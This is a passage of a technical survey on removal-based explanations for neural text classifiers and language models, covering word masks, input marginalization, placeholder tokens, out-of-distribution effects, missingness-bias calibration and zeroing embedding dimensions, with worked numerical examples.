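Chen and Ji (2020) trained a classifier together with its word masks in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. Their method learns a probability of keeping each word in the vocabulary. During training, it randomly keeps or zeroes word vectors according to these probabilities. Chen and Ji compare this to word dropout with a separate rate for each word. When predicting, the trained classifier multiplies each word's vector by that word's probability. A low probability shows that the classifier learned to make predictions using little of that word's vector. It does not measure the word's effect on an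 existing classifier, because the classifier and the masks were trained together.

In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) keep the classifier fixed and train a second network to produce a mask for each input. The training rewards masks that preserve the correct classification and whose inverses (1 minus each mask value) make the classifier's output nearly uniform. It also limits how much of the sequence the mask reveals and favors similar values for neighboring tokens. They intend the method for text but tested it on a classifier that assigns DNA sequences to groups of organisms.

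The classifier identified the genus with 71.7% accuracy on the original sequences and 69.9% with the soft masks. Accuracy fell to 40.9% when Berman and colleagues rounded each mask value to 0 or 1. The average value had been 0.73 and even low values rarely reached zero, so rounding may have removed information the classifier needed. The added zeros may also have disrupted the classifier. To test this second explanation, they classified the highlighted stretches separately, with no zeros in between, and accuracy was 36.3%. This makes the first explanation more likely, although short stretches also lose their context.

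Berman and colleagues argue that a soft mask preserves a word's meaning because it scales the word's vector without changing its direction. However, if the mask is applied before BERT adds the position vector, the direction of the sum does change. Mean pooling caused another problem, because their classifier's output was not uniform even for a fully masked sequence. They had to apply the mask again just before the averaging.

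A soft mask shrinks a word's vector, for example to a quarter of its size. No text produces such a vector, so the mask measures how sensitive the network is to the vector's size, not how it would respond to different wording. These can differ a great deal, since halving a word's vector need not halve the word's effect.

### Averaging over substitutes

Kim and colleagues proposed to keep the altered text realistic by replacing the word with other words. Their method, input marginalization, first puts a mask token in the word's place and runs BERT to get a probability for every possible replacement. It then runs the classifier on the text with each replacement, never with the mask token, and averages the outputs using the probabilities as weights.

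Let $x_{-i}$ be the text without word $i$, and $V$ the vocabulary. If $f(x_{-i}, v)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the class in question when $v$ fills the gap, the average is

$$m_i = \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, v).$$

The score is the difference in log-odds, with logarithms to base 2:

$$a_i = \log_2\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} - \log_2\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a review with the word "superb" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and the language model proposes three replacements.

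| Replacement | Probability of the replacement | Classifier's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| long | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.150 |

The products add up to 0.595. The log-odds are 4.25 for the original review and 0.56 for the average, so the score of "superb" is about 3.7.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and trying every replacement for one word would take that many runs of the classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore ignore replacements with a probability of 0.00001 or less and rescale the sum to compensate. This left an average of 791 replacements per word, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the whole vocabulary. With a cutoff of 0.001, only 33 remained and the correlation was still 0.993.

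The method also works for several tokens at once. For two tokens, the probability of a pair of replacements is the probability of the first with both positions hidden, times the probability of the second once the first is in place. With 791 replacements per position, there are about 626,000 pairs, so properly removing a rare word that consists of several tokens takes a lot of computation. Replacing only one of its tokens takes less, but the rest of the word stays in the text and restricts what can fill the gap.

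Substitution preserves the length of the text when one token replaces another, and it usually preserves the grammar. However, the replacement itself also affects the classifier's output. For the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", BERT's suggestions include "a", with a probability of 0.009, and "not", with 0.002. The classifier's output is 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". The score therefore compares the original word with its possible replacements, not with its absence.

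Comparing a word with alternatives that could take its place can change how we interpret its score. Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the negative class in reviews where it softened "disappointing", because it makes a review less negative than stronger alternatives such as "very" do. Replacing "bit" with a padding token did not reveal this effect.

The scores also depend on the language model, even when the classifier stays the same. Using BERT without further training on reviews, Kim and colleagues obtained scores of 0.256 for "film" and 0.631 for "movie" in two positive reviews. After they trained the language model on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. They regarded this as an improvement because they judged that neither word should matter much to sentiment, but a real classifier might well respond to "movie".

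Kim and colleagues also tried choosing replacement words by their overall frequency in the training data, regardless of context. This resembles using the overall rate, as Janzing and colleagues recommend. Kim and colleagues found the resulting explanations misleading, again because of the words they highlighted. Their comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the context should determine the replacements.

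### Words that the context gives away

The sum in input marginalization includes the original word, and BERT often assigns that word a high probability, so the score can be low even when the classifier depends heavily on the word. Suppose BERT gives "superb" a probability of 0.98 and the only alternative 0.02, and the classifier outputs 0.95 with "superb" and 0.10 with the alternative. The sum is then 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.933, and the score is only about 0.45.

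To see why, let $q$ be the probability of the original word and $\bar f$ the average output for all the other replacements. Then

$$f(x) - m_i = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\big).$$

With $q$ at 0.98, the average output can never be more than 0.02 below the original, however much the classifier uses the word.

Pham and colleagues regard BERT's tendency to restore the original word as a basic flaw of the method. They measured how often BERT's first choice for a missing word was the original. The rate was 49% for sentences from film reviews, 59% for pairs of sentences in a test of logical inference, and 65% for reading-comprehension passages, which average about 300 tokens and so give BERT more context. For words that human annotators had marked as important, the rates were 41%, 43% and 69%, so the problem also affects words that people would expect an explanation to highlight.

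When BERT's first choice was right, BERT had given it an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues infer that the score of such a word cannot exceed about 0.19. That limit applies to differences in probability, but the scores of Kim and colleagues are differences in log-odds, so a predictable word can still get a high score from a very confident classifier. For example, if the classifier's output with "superb" is 0.999 instead of 0.95 and the other numbers stay the same, the average is 0.981 and the score is 4.3. This is higher than the 3.7 in the first example, although BERT still predicts "superb" with a probability of 0.98.

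The flaw remains for words that BERT can predict with near certainty. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, BERT gives "hot" in "hot air balloons" a probability of 0.9997. With a classifier output of 0.999, the score of "hot" must then be below 0.4.

One could leave the original word out of the average. In the example with 0.95, the score would then rise from 0.45 to 7.4, because it would depend entirely on a replacement that BERT gives a probability of 2%. Pham and colleagues reject this remedy because it would fill the gap with implausible words and produce the unnatural texts the method was designed to avoid. In "a good stepping stone", the next candidates after "stepping" are "rolling", with a probability of 0.005, and "casting", with 0.002.

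A low score is arguably correct for such words. If the rest of the sentence already implies "hot", the word adds almost no information, and a classifier that could fill in gaps would hardly need it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) interpret low scores this way in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. They applied a related method to eight small language models and also calculated the entropy of each gap, which is zero when only one replacement is possible and grows as more become likely. Scores near zero mostly occurred where entropy was low, meaning that the context largely determined the word.

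The older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had more near-zero scores at high entropy, where many words could have filled the gap and the choice made little difference to the response. A score near zero can therefore have two causes, and the entropy helps to tell them apart. But low entropy doesn't show whether the model would have responded to a different word.

The reply is sound if we want to know how much information a word adds to its context, but not if we want to know what the classifier used. A classifier may rely on "hot" even though the word is predictable from "air balloons". Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of a classifier's last layer three times, and the scores of "hot" and "air" stayed near zero each time. A score that stays the same however the classifier uses a word can't show whether the classifier relied on it. Researchers who use the method should at least report the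 probability of the original word, so that readers can recognize such cases.

### Language models without a mask token

Most current large language models generate text from left to right and have no mask token. To classify a review with such a model, one asks it for a label and compares the probabilities of answers such as "positive" and "negative". Deletion works as before, but placeholders and substitution need some adaptation.

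The common solution is to use another special token as the mask. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked many sets of words to study how combinations of words affect the answers of 50 open models. They used a model's unknown token if it had a suitable one, and otherwise its padding token. The mask was therefore the unknown token for Llama 2 and Mistral, a reserved token with no assigned use for Llama 3, the end-of-text token for many Qwen models, and an image-padding token for four Qwen3 models.

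Qin and colleagues write that their replacement cancels a word's meaning without introducing unfamiliar input, which seems too optimistic. Language models learn little about padding tokens because developers normally exclude them from the training objective, but an end-of-text token has a strong learned meaning. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids using it for padding because the model would then never learn when to stop writing. If this token replaces "green" in "He is a green hand", the input marks the end of a document in the middle of a sentence.

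The choice of token can also differ within a family of models. Qin and colleagues used the image-padding token for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the end-of-text token for those with 4 and 32 billion. Comparing word effects across these sizes would therefore also mean comparing two ways of removing a word.

Researchers must decide which parts of a prompt they can remove. A prompt contains instructions and formatting as well as the text to classify, and removing a marker that separates the user's message from the reply could disrupt the whole task. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) keeps such structural tokens fixed in Llama models and alters only the rest. Qin and colleagues also keep the words of the prompt template, and they remove whole words instead of tokens because models split words differently. Llama 2 splits "Elements" into two tokens, while a Qwen3 model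 treats it as one.

Substitution is harder because a left-to-right model predicts a word only from the words before it. Shilpika and colleagues solve this with Bayes' rule. They weight a replacement $v$ by the probability that it follows the earlier words, multiplied by the probability of the later words once $v$ is in place:

$$w_v \propto P(v \mid \text{earlier words}) \times P(\text{later words} \mid \text{earlier words}, v).$$

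Suppose "hot" and "cold" are equally likely after "people prepare", but "air balloons" is 200 times as likely after "hot" as after "cold". If these are the only candidates, "hot" gets a weight of 200/201, or 0.995. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the original prompt to its weighted average probability over all replacements. The response can be a single label such as "positive". The method needs no mask token, but it has the same difficulty with predictable words.

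It also works on single tokens, which can lead to odd replacements. In one prompt, a Llama model's tokenizer split the heading "Passage" into "Pass" and "age". The second token had a negative score, meaning the model would have assigned its own response a higher probability with a different token there. The top replacement was "entence", which turned the heading into "Passentence". When Shilpika and colleagues put this non-word into the prompt, the model gave a more coherent answer. The experiment tested the effect of replacing the token "age", but it did not remove the word "Passage".

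### Comparing scores from different operators

Scores from different removal operators can't be converted into one another, unlike scores that differ only in their units, such as 3.7 in base-2 log-odds and about 2.6 with natural logarithms. Replacing one comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding token lowers the probability of a positive review by 0.089. Replacing the same comma with "a" lowers it by 0.002, and with "not" by 0.522. All three numbers are correct, but each measures the effect of a different replacement.

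The typical size of the scores also differs, by an amount that depends on the texts. On a scale from −1 to 1, Pham and colleagues found an average absolute score of 0.22 for deletion and 0.17 for input marginalization on film reviews. On the long reading-comprehension passages, the averages were 0.09 and 0.02. A fixed threshold for important words would therefore select many more words under one operator than under the other. Comparing ranks instead of sizes solves only part of the problem, because side effects such as broken grammar vary from word to word and can change the ranking.

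Even two versions of the same operator can produce different scores. To save time, Pham and colleagues limited input marginalization to BERT's ten most likely replacements, which account for 81% of the probability on film reviews. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those from the original cutoff. In a review that described a documentary as "emotionally diluted", the word "emotionally" scored 0.4 with the original cutoff and 4.1 with the ten replacements.

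## Why models misread inputs with missing words

Training on thousands of reviews shapes a classifier's output for an ordinary review. An edited review may contain a mask token or a row of zeros that never appeared in training. If training did little to determine the classifier's output for such a review, the second premise fails, and the word effect no longer reflects what the classifier learned about texts.

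### A response that no example fixed

Researchers call such edited texts out-of-distribution inputs. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that a model may do worse on inputs with missing features because information is gone or because the input is strange, and the result doesn't show which. Hase and colleagues think this objection fails for a single trained model, because the original and edited texts differ only in the edit, so the edit caused the entire change in the output. Training on masked texts might have changed the response, but it would also have produced a different model.

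Hase and colleagues call explanations "socially misaligned" when they rely on masked inputs unlike any the model was trained on, because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Someone who reads that "boring" lowered a review's score by 0.3 expects the number to reflect how the model learned to treat that word as evidence. They don't expect it to depend on the network's design, the training settings or the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training limits the influence of these factors on ordinary reviews, though not completely. Since the training data contain no masked reviews, the factors help to determine the model's output on them, and therefore the score.

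Their example is a BERT classifier trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves only the mask token, so every word's effect is its own output minus the same number, the output for the mask token. No dictionary entry fixes that number. Suppose two training runs with different seeds agree on every word but not on the mask token:

| Word | Output in both runs | Effect if the mask token gets 0.50 | Effect if the mask token gets 0.80 |
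|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| fine | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| awful | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.75 |

"Fine" counts toward a positive rating in one run and against it in the other, although the two classifiers treat every real word identically. The ranking of the words by effect stays the same here because the error is constant. In a longer text, a classifier's response to a mask token can depend on the surrounding tokens, so the ranking can change too.

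BERT's pre-training includes mask tokens but never links them to sentiment. The argument therefore gives a real reason that scores can be wrong, but no estimate of how wrong they are. A direct test would compare the same word's effect across classifiers that differ only in their seed. The experiment Hase and colleagues used to compare operators is less direct because it measures accuracy.

### Five operators compared

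Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI, with ten seeds for each combination. SST-2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then used each of the five operators described earlier to remove 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. Every operator removed the same tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy between operators to how unfamiliar the resulting texts were.

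The mask token and the closed attention mask did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.6 points with BERT and 5.5 with RoBERTa. On SST-2, it did so by up to 2.4 points with BERT and 4.7 with RoBERTa. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token with BERT on SST-2. Substitution was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

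They also tried a remedy they call Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label and between 50 and 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. With BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all the differences between the four operators they tested this way. They left out substitution because it would have taken too much computation. The largest remaining gap they report is 2.2 points, between the closed attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed.

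Both kinds of classifier received the same remaining words, so the gain of 22.9 points means those words contained enough evidence for many more correct answers than the ordinary classifier gave. Much of the ordinary classifier's loss therefore came from how it handled the damaged text rather than from missing information.

### What accuracy can tell us about familiarity

Accuracy is a doubtful measure of how familiar a text is to a classifier. When a language model replaces the missing words with ones that fit, the result should look more like an ordinary review than a row of mask tokens does, yet accuracy was far lower with substitution. This is probably because the new words add evidence of their own. If "dull" replaces "gripping" in a review, the classifier can classify the new sentence correctly and still be marked wrong, because the label belongs to the original review.

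Accuracy can also fail to reveal a problem, because it changes only when the predicted label changes, while most word effects are differences in probability or log-odds. If a mask token always lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.80, accuracy stays the same, but every word in the review gets a spurious effect of 0.17.

Accuracy is easier to interpret when a mask token replaces every token in a text. Only the text's length is left, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) found in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Missing information can't explain this, since always guessing the same label doesn't use the text at all.

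No such baseline exists for texts with only some words masked, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF. It records the values inside the network for a set of reference texts prepared in the same way as the training texts. It then checks whether a new masked text's values are extreme by comparison, and combines the results into one probability. A low probability is evidence that the text is out-of-distribution, but a high one doesn't prove that it is in-distribution. Only classifiers trained on masked texts consistently passed the test.

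The internal test doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, and on one set of artificial reasoning questions it flagged fully masked texts even though the classifier handled them well. Madsen and colleagues think the reference set contained too few such texts. Using accuracy and the internal test together is safer than using either alone, because they fail for different reasons.

### One missing word or many

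Pham and colleagues doubt that unfamiliar inputs matter much when only one word is missing. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost after different edits:

| Edit | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

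Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token rarely changed the classifier's prediction, and that replacing it with a more natural token helped little. They conclude that leave-one-out scores don't need realistic substitutes. This fits with BERT's pre-training, in which about 12% of tokens were mask tokens. One gap in a 20-word review is 5% of its words, well below that level, while ten gaps are 50%.

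Their evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because a small loss of accuracy is compatible with a shift in probability that distorts every score. For a confident classifier, the shift may be large compared with the effects of most words. The drop in probability that Kim and colleagues found after replacing a comma with a padding token doesn't count as a loss of accuracy. Removing one word is probably safe for finding the word that dominates a decision, but less safe for claims about small effects, such as whether "film" or "movie" contributes anything.

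The losses in the bottom row apply to LIME, a popular explanation method that makes many copies of a text, removes a random set of about half the words from each, and fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs. They also apply to Shapley values, which are computed by adding words to a text in random order. A given word is equally likely to be added at any point, so on average half of the other words are still missing when it is added. Both methods therefore depend much more on how the classifier handles fragments than leave-one-out scores do.

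More natural replacements might therefore help these methods more. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's copies. The resulting explanations did slightly better in tests that remove the top-ranked words and retrain the classifier, but agreed no better with the words people had highlighted. *LIME-LLM* (2026) fills the gaps with a large language model, under instructions designed to test particular hypotheses. It reports more stable and plausible explanations than those from random removal or unrestricted rewriting. Filling the gaps avoids damaged sentences, but each replacement gives the classifier new evidence, as in the substitution experiment.

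### Training a classifier to accept gaps

Researchers can instead train a classifier to handle missing words before they explain its predictions. Hase and colleagues train on intact texts and on texts missing at least half their tokens. This omits texts with fewer gaps, including those missing a single token, which leave-one-out scores require. Madsen and colleagues cover the whole range with masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, the method picks a rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random.

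Training on both masked and intact texts caused no loss of accuracy on intact texts in tests on 16 classification datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa. Training only on masked texts did reduce accuracy and often failed to converge. The mixed method needed somewhat more training, up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger model sometimes failed to learn two of the artificial reasoning tasks, in up to three of five runs.

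Both methods give a masked text its original label, so they train the classifier to predict the probability of each label given the words that remain. In the reviews where "loved" and "soundtrack" always occur together, a masked copy that shows only "soundtrack" always has a positive label. The classifier learns to rate that copy as positive, so masking "loved" has no effect. Its output on masked text is then the context-dependent average that Covert and colleagues favor, and words implied by their neighbors again get scores near zero. Here, though, the low score describes the classifier correctly, because the classifier has learned from masked texts to use "soundtrack" when "loved" is missing.

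The method also needs a model with a mask token. Madsen and colleagues did not extend it to language models that write from left to right, but they suggested ways to do so in later work, such as telling the model in the prompt that parts of the text may be redacted.

### Gaps in large language models

According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), current language models may still respond to unnatural text in ways unrelated to the task, such as by refusing to answer. A researcher measuring the probability of the answer "positive" would then record a large effect for whichever word was missing.

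Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also say that completely removing tokens can produce out-of-distribution inputs in models such as Llama and Mistral. They build on a method that is softer in that it keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability that depends on the word's importance score. But their formula multiplies each word's whole vector by 1 or 0, so the model still receives vectors of zeros.

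*Noiser* (2025) avoids this by adding small noise to the word vectors, within limits that leave the prediction unchanged. Its inputs stay closer to those the model was trained on, but the method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word. Removing the word is a much larger change and may have a different effect.

A more thorough solution is to pre-train the model on text with missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct text with any proportion of its tokens masked, from none to all. They require interventions to be valid, meaning that they belong to a family of changes the model was trained on. Masking meets this condition in Steerling-8B, but they argue that zero vectors and padding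 tokens don't meet it in ordinary left-to-right models.

The description of the mask token as a learned sign for "no information at this position" is only partly right, because the model, like BERT, may infer a predictable word from its context.

They compute the actual scores with Integrated Gradients rather than by simply replacing each word with the mask token. This method moves a word's vector in small steps from the mask token's vector to its own and adds up the output's slope along the way. They write that the model has been trained on the states along this path. But training either masks a word completely or leaves it unchanged, so the model has seen both ends of the path but not the intermediate steps, such as a vector halfway between the mask token and "boring".

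### Missingness bias

Sometimes a placeholder pushes predictions in one direction regardless of which features it replaces. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a study of image classifiers. Blacking out parts of a picture skewed predictions toward unrelated categories, and LIME's explanations became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

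The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each category on intact and on edited inputs. Let $p_c$ be the share of intact texts that the model $f$ assigns to category $c$, and $p'_c$ the share of edited texts. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$B(f) = \sum_c p'_c \,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}.$$

It is zero if the shares are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a classifier calls half of all intact reviews positive, but 80% of them once random words are masked. Then

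$$B(f) = 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

The measure uses only the total share of predictions in each category, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If masking turns 40 of 100 positive predictions negative and 40 of 100 negative ones positive, the measured bias is zero even though 80 predictions have changed. A shift in the shares also isn't always an error. A spam filter should find less spam when random words are missing, because some of those words are evidence of spam. The measure works best when there is no reason for missing words to favor one category, as in multiple-choice questions where the position of the right answer is arbitrary.

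### Correcting the output instead of the model

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that this bias is often a superficial fault that needs no retraining. Their method, MCal, leaves the model as it is and adjusts only its logits, the raw scores for the categories. If $z$ is the list of logits for an edited text, MCal replaces it with

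$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. For four categories, that makes 20 numbers to learn. The training examples are pairs of an intact text and an edited copy, and the adjustment learns to predict from the copy's logits the category that the model chose for the intact text. This is a convex problem, so any minimum that the training finds is the best possible one. Because the bias depends on how much of the text is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate adjustment for each removal rate.

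For example, suppose a mask token lowers the log-odds of a positive review by 0.5, whichever word it replaces. Masking "the" then has a measured effect of 0.5, and masking "great" has one of 2.5. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of every text with one masked word corrects these effects to 0 and 2.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on pictures, tables of patient data and two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. For the questions they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, and replaced up to 90% of the words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". They compared the resulting bias with that of several alternatives:

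| Method | Bias on MedQA | Bias on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder string, no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Closed attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retraining on questions with missing words | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

Suppose a model chooses each of four answers equally often on intact questions. If one answer's share rises from 25% to 50% on edited questions and the other three split the rest evenly, the bias is 0.14. If the share rises only to 27%, the bias is about 0.001. MCal did not reduce accuracy on MedQA at any removal rate.

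The comparison with retraining gives MCal an advantage, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate MCal adjustment for every removal rate but retrained the model only once, on questions in which each token had a 50% chance of removal. They report that a single MCal adjustment for all rates typically does worse than retraining. With longer training on tabular data, retraining beat MCal in some cases. Retraining also left the bias on MedQA slightly higher than before, which is suspicious given how much it helped Hase and colleagues with BERT. A better retraining procedure might have changed the ranking.

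MCal's low values are also partly a result of how it is fitted. Fitting an adjustment in this way, with a free constant for each category, makes the average predicted probabilities on its training pairs equal the category shares on intact texts. The bias measure uses the chosen categories instead of the probabilities, so the match isn't exact, but MCal still comes close to optimizing the number reported in the table. The low values are therefore weak evidence that MCal repairs the response to each individual text.

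MCal probably often can't distinguish missing evidence from a broken sentence, because it receives only the logits. If masking "great" and masking "the" produce the same logits, the first because evidence is missing and the second because the sentence no longer makes sense, both get the same correction. In a two-category classifier, a correction that only shifts and stretches the log-odds can't change the order of the leave-one-out effects within a review. It can correct their size and sign, as it would in the dictionary example, but a word that ranks too high because its removal breaks the grammar will still rank too high.

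Sridhar and colleagues report better explanations after the correction, but their quantitative test used brain scans. For text, they give an example with GPT-4o-mini, using a question about a patient's symptoms. The corrected explanation gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and less to "suprapubic", a word for a part of the abdomen. They say that medical experts would have to confirm that this is an improvement. Even that would only show that the explanation makes better medical sense, and the model might still have relied on "suprapubic".

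### Which model the scores describe

If a remedy changes the model, the scores may not describe the model people use. Suppose a company has been filtering complaints with an ordinary BERT classifier for a year and wants to know why the classifier rejected one of them. The company could train a second classifier on masked texts and measure word effects there. But the second classifier may have learned to rely on other words, as with "soundtrack", so its scores don't explain the rejection. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar raise this objection to earlier tests of explanations, which retrain a classifier after removing the supposedly important words. They want to measure the same model that is deployed, which requires training it on masked texts before deployment. The company could do this for its next classifier with little or no loss of accuracy.

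MCal changes less because it alters only the conversion of the network's logits into a final answer. Even so, Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a different classifier, and they intend people to deploy it. If the company keeps the old one, a corrected word effect is the old classifier's actual output minus an output it never produced. The correction can reasonably estimate how the classifier would have responded without the bias, but the estimate depends on the pairs of texts used to fit it.

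For a classifier already in use, the uncorrected effect remains the only direct measurement. Because this effect may include the classifier's response to the placeholder, the company can repeat the measurement with a mask token, an attention mask that hides the word, and a few hand-picked substitutes. If "refund" has a large effect under all of them, an odd response to one placeholder is unlikely to explain it. If the effect appears only with zero vectors, it probably comes mostly from the classifier's response to zeros rather than from the removal of "refund".

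## Setting embedding dimensions and hidden units to zero

A researcher can also set some of the network's internal numbers to zero while leaving every word of a review in place. The change in the output is again exact, but it is harder to interpret than a word effect because the researcher has to know what the zeroed numbers represented. Premise 4 requires that they carry only one feature. This often fails, more because of how the network stores information than because of what it learned about reviews.

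### Three kinds of embedding dropout

"Embedding dropout" can mean three interventions. Suppose BERT splits "entirely predictable and lacks energy" into seven tokens, counting the two it adds. Their embeddings contain 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers. Zeroing the vector for "lacks" changes 768 of them and tests the effect of that word. Zeroing one dimension in every token changes 7 and tests the effect of that dimension. Zeroing entries at random, at BERT's default rate of 0.1, changes about 538 numbers scattered across words and dimensions, so a single run can't isolate the effect of any one word or dimension.

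Zhang and Yang call the second kind "semantic dropout" because they assume that different dimensions may hold different meanings. They used it only in training, where a wrong assumption does little harm. When an experiment applies it to a trained classifier, the whole interpretation of the results depends on that assumption.

Such an experiment normally uses a fixed mask, which zeroes the same entries on every run and leaves the others at their usual values. Random masks can also measure a unit's effect if the researcher runs the trained network many times and compares averages. Suppose each unit stays on with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and let $m_j = 1$ when unit $j$ is on. The estimate is

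$$D_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid m_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid m_j = 0].$$

Unit $j$ is turned on or off at random, so the other units are on equally often in both groups, and any difference between the two averages must come from unit $j$.

Averaging a unit's effect over random masks can reveal backups that switching off one unit with all others on would miss. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two units is on. When both are on, zeroing either one alone doesn't change the output. But if random masks keep each unit on independently with probability 0.5, the average output is 1 when the first unit is on and 0.5 when it is off, so its average effect is 0.5.

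The same set of runs gives an estimate for every unit, but the estimates are noisy. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 1,600 runs give each effect a standard error of about 0.01, which may exceed the true effect of most units. Another problem is that each run sets half the units to zero, whereas training at a dropout rate of 0.1 zeroed only about a tenth of them. As with a fixed mask, the remaining units should keep their usual values, without dropout's rescaling.

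### Dimensions that carry word frequency

Li and colleagues set individual dimensions of word vectors to zero. The 50-dimensional vectors came from word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on eight tasks, including labelling parts of speech, recognizing names, rating the sentiment of single words and predicting how common a word is.

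Let $S_e$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example $e$, and $S_e^{\neg d}$ the same quantity with dimension $d$ at zero. Over a set $E$ of examples, the importance of the dimension is

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{S_e^{\neg d} - S_e}{S_e}.$$

Li and colleagues print the terms of the numerator in the opposite order, but their scores are positive when erasure does harm, which fits this version. Dividing by $S_e$ gives great weight to examples on which the network was confident. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 scores only 1.4. The scale is also asymmetric, since no score can be lower than −1. When Li and colleagues applied the formula to words, "masterpiece" scored 104 in one network, while the lowest score they list is −0.93.

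With word2vec, the networks relied on some dimensions much more than others, and related tasks relied on some of the same ones. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. Importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions only after they removed both. The values in these two dimensions track word frequency, which accounts for 55% of the variance in dimension 31 and 27% in dimension 26 in a linear fit.

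| GloVe vectors used in training | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment | Frequency (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 dimensions | 91.2% | 95.4% | 85.7% | 0.349 |
| Without 31 | 91.5% | 95.4% | 81.8% | 0.355 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 91.4% | 95.9% | 86.0% | 0.413 |
| All 50, with dropout of 0.2 | 85.7% | 95.3% | 82.0% | 0.861 |

Removing the dimensions and retraining hardly changed accuracy. Sentiment accuracy fell by about 17 of 446 test words without dimension 31, but this drop disappeared when dimension 26 was also removed, so it is probably due to chance. The error in predicting frequency, however, rose by 18%, as expected if the two dimensions encode frequency.

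The large importance scores are compatible with the stable accuracy because they come from different tests. Zeroing dimension 31 in a trained network shows that this network relied on it, while retraining without it shows that the other dimensions held enough information to maintain accuracy. The first result is needed to explain an existing classifier, and the second to decide which dimensions to store.

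Training with dropout spread importance more evenly across dimensions, although dimensions 31 and 26 still stood out for frequency. It also lowered most accuracies. The word vectors were the same with and without dropout, so a dimension's importance is a property of the trained network, not of the vectors. Importance was also more even in the higher hidden layers than in the input. If 50 units contribute to a decision, each can have a low score even though the decision depends on them together.

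Newer language models also have dimensions tied to token frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines outlier dimensions, which take unusually extreme values, and reports that zeroing them greatly changes the models' predictions. With only the outlier dimensions left on, most of the models tended to predict very common tokens such as "the", "and" and "in".

### Why a coordinate need not be a feature

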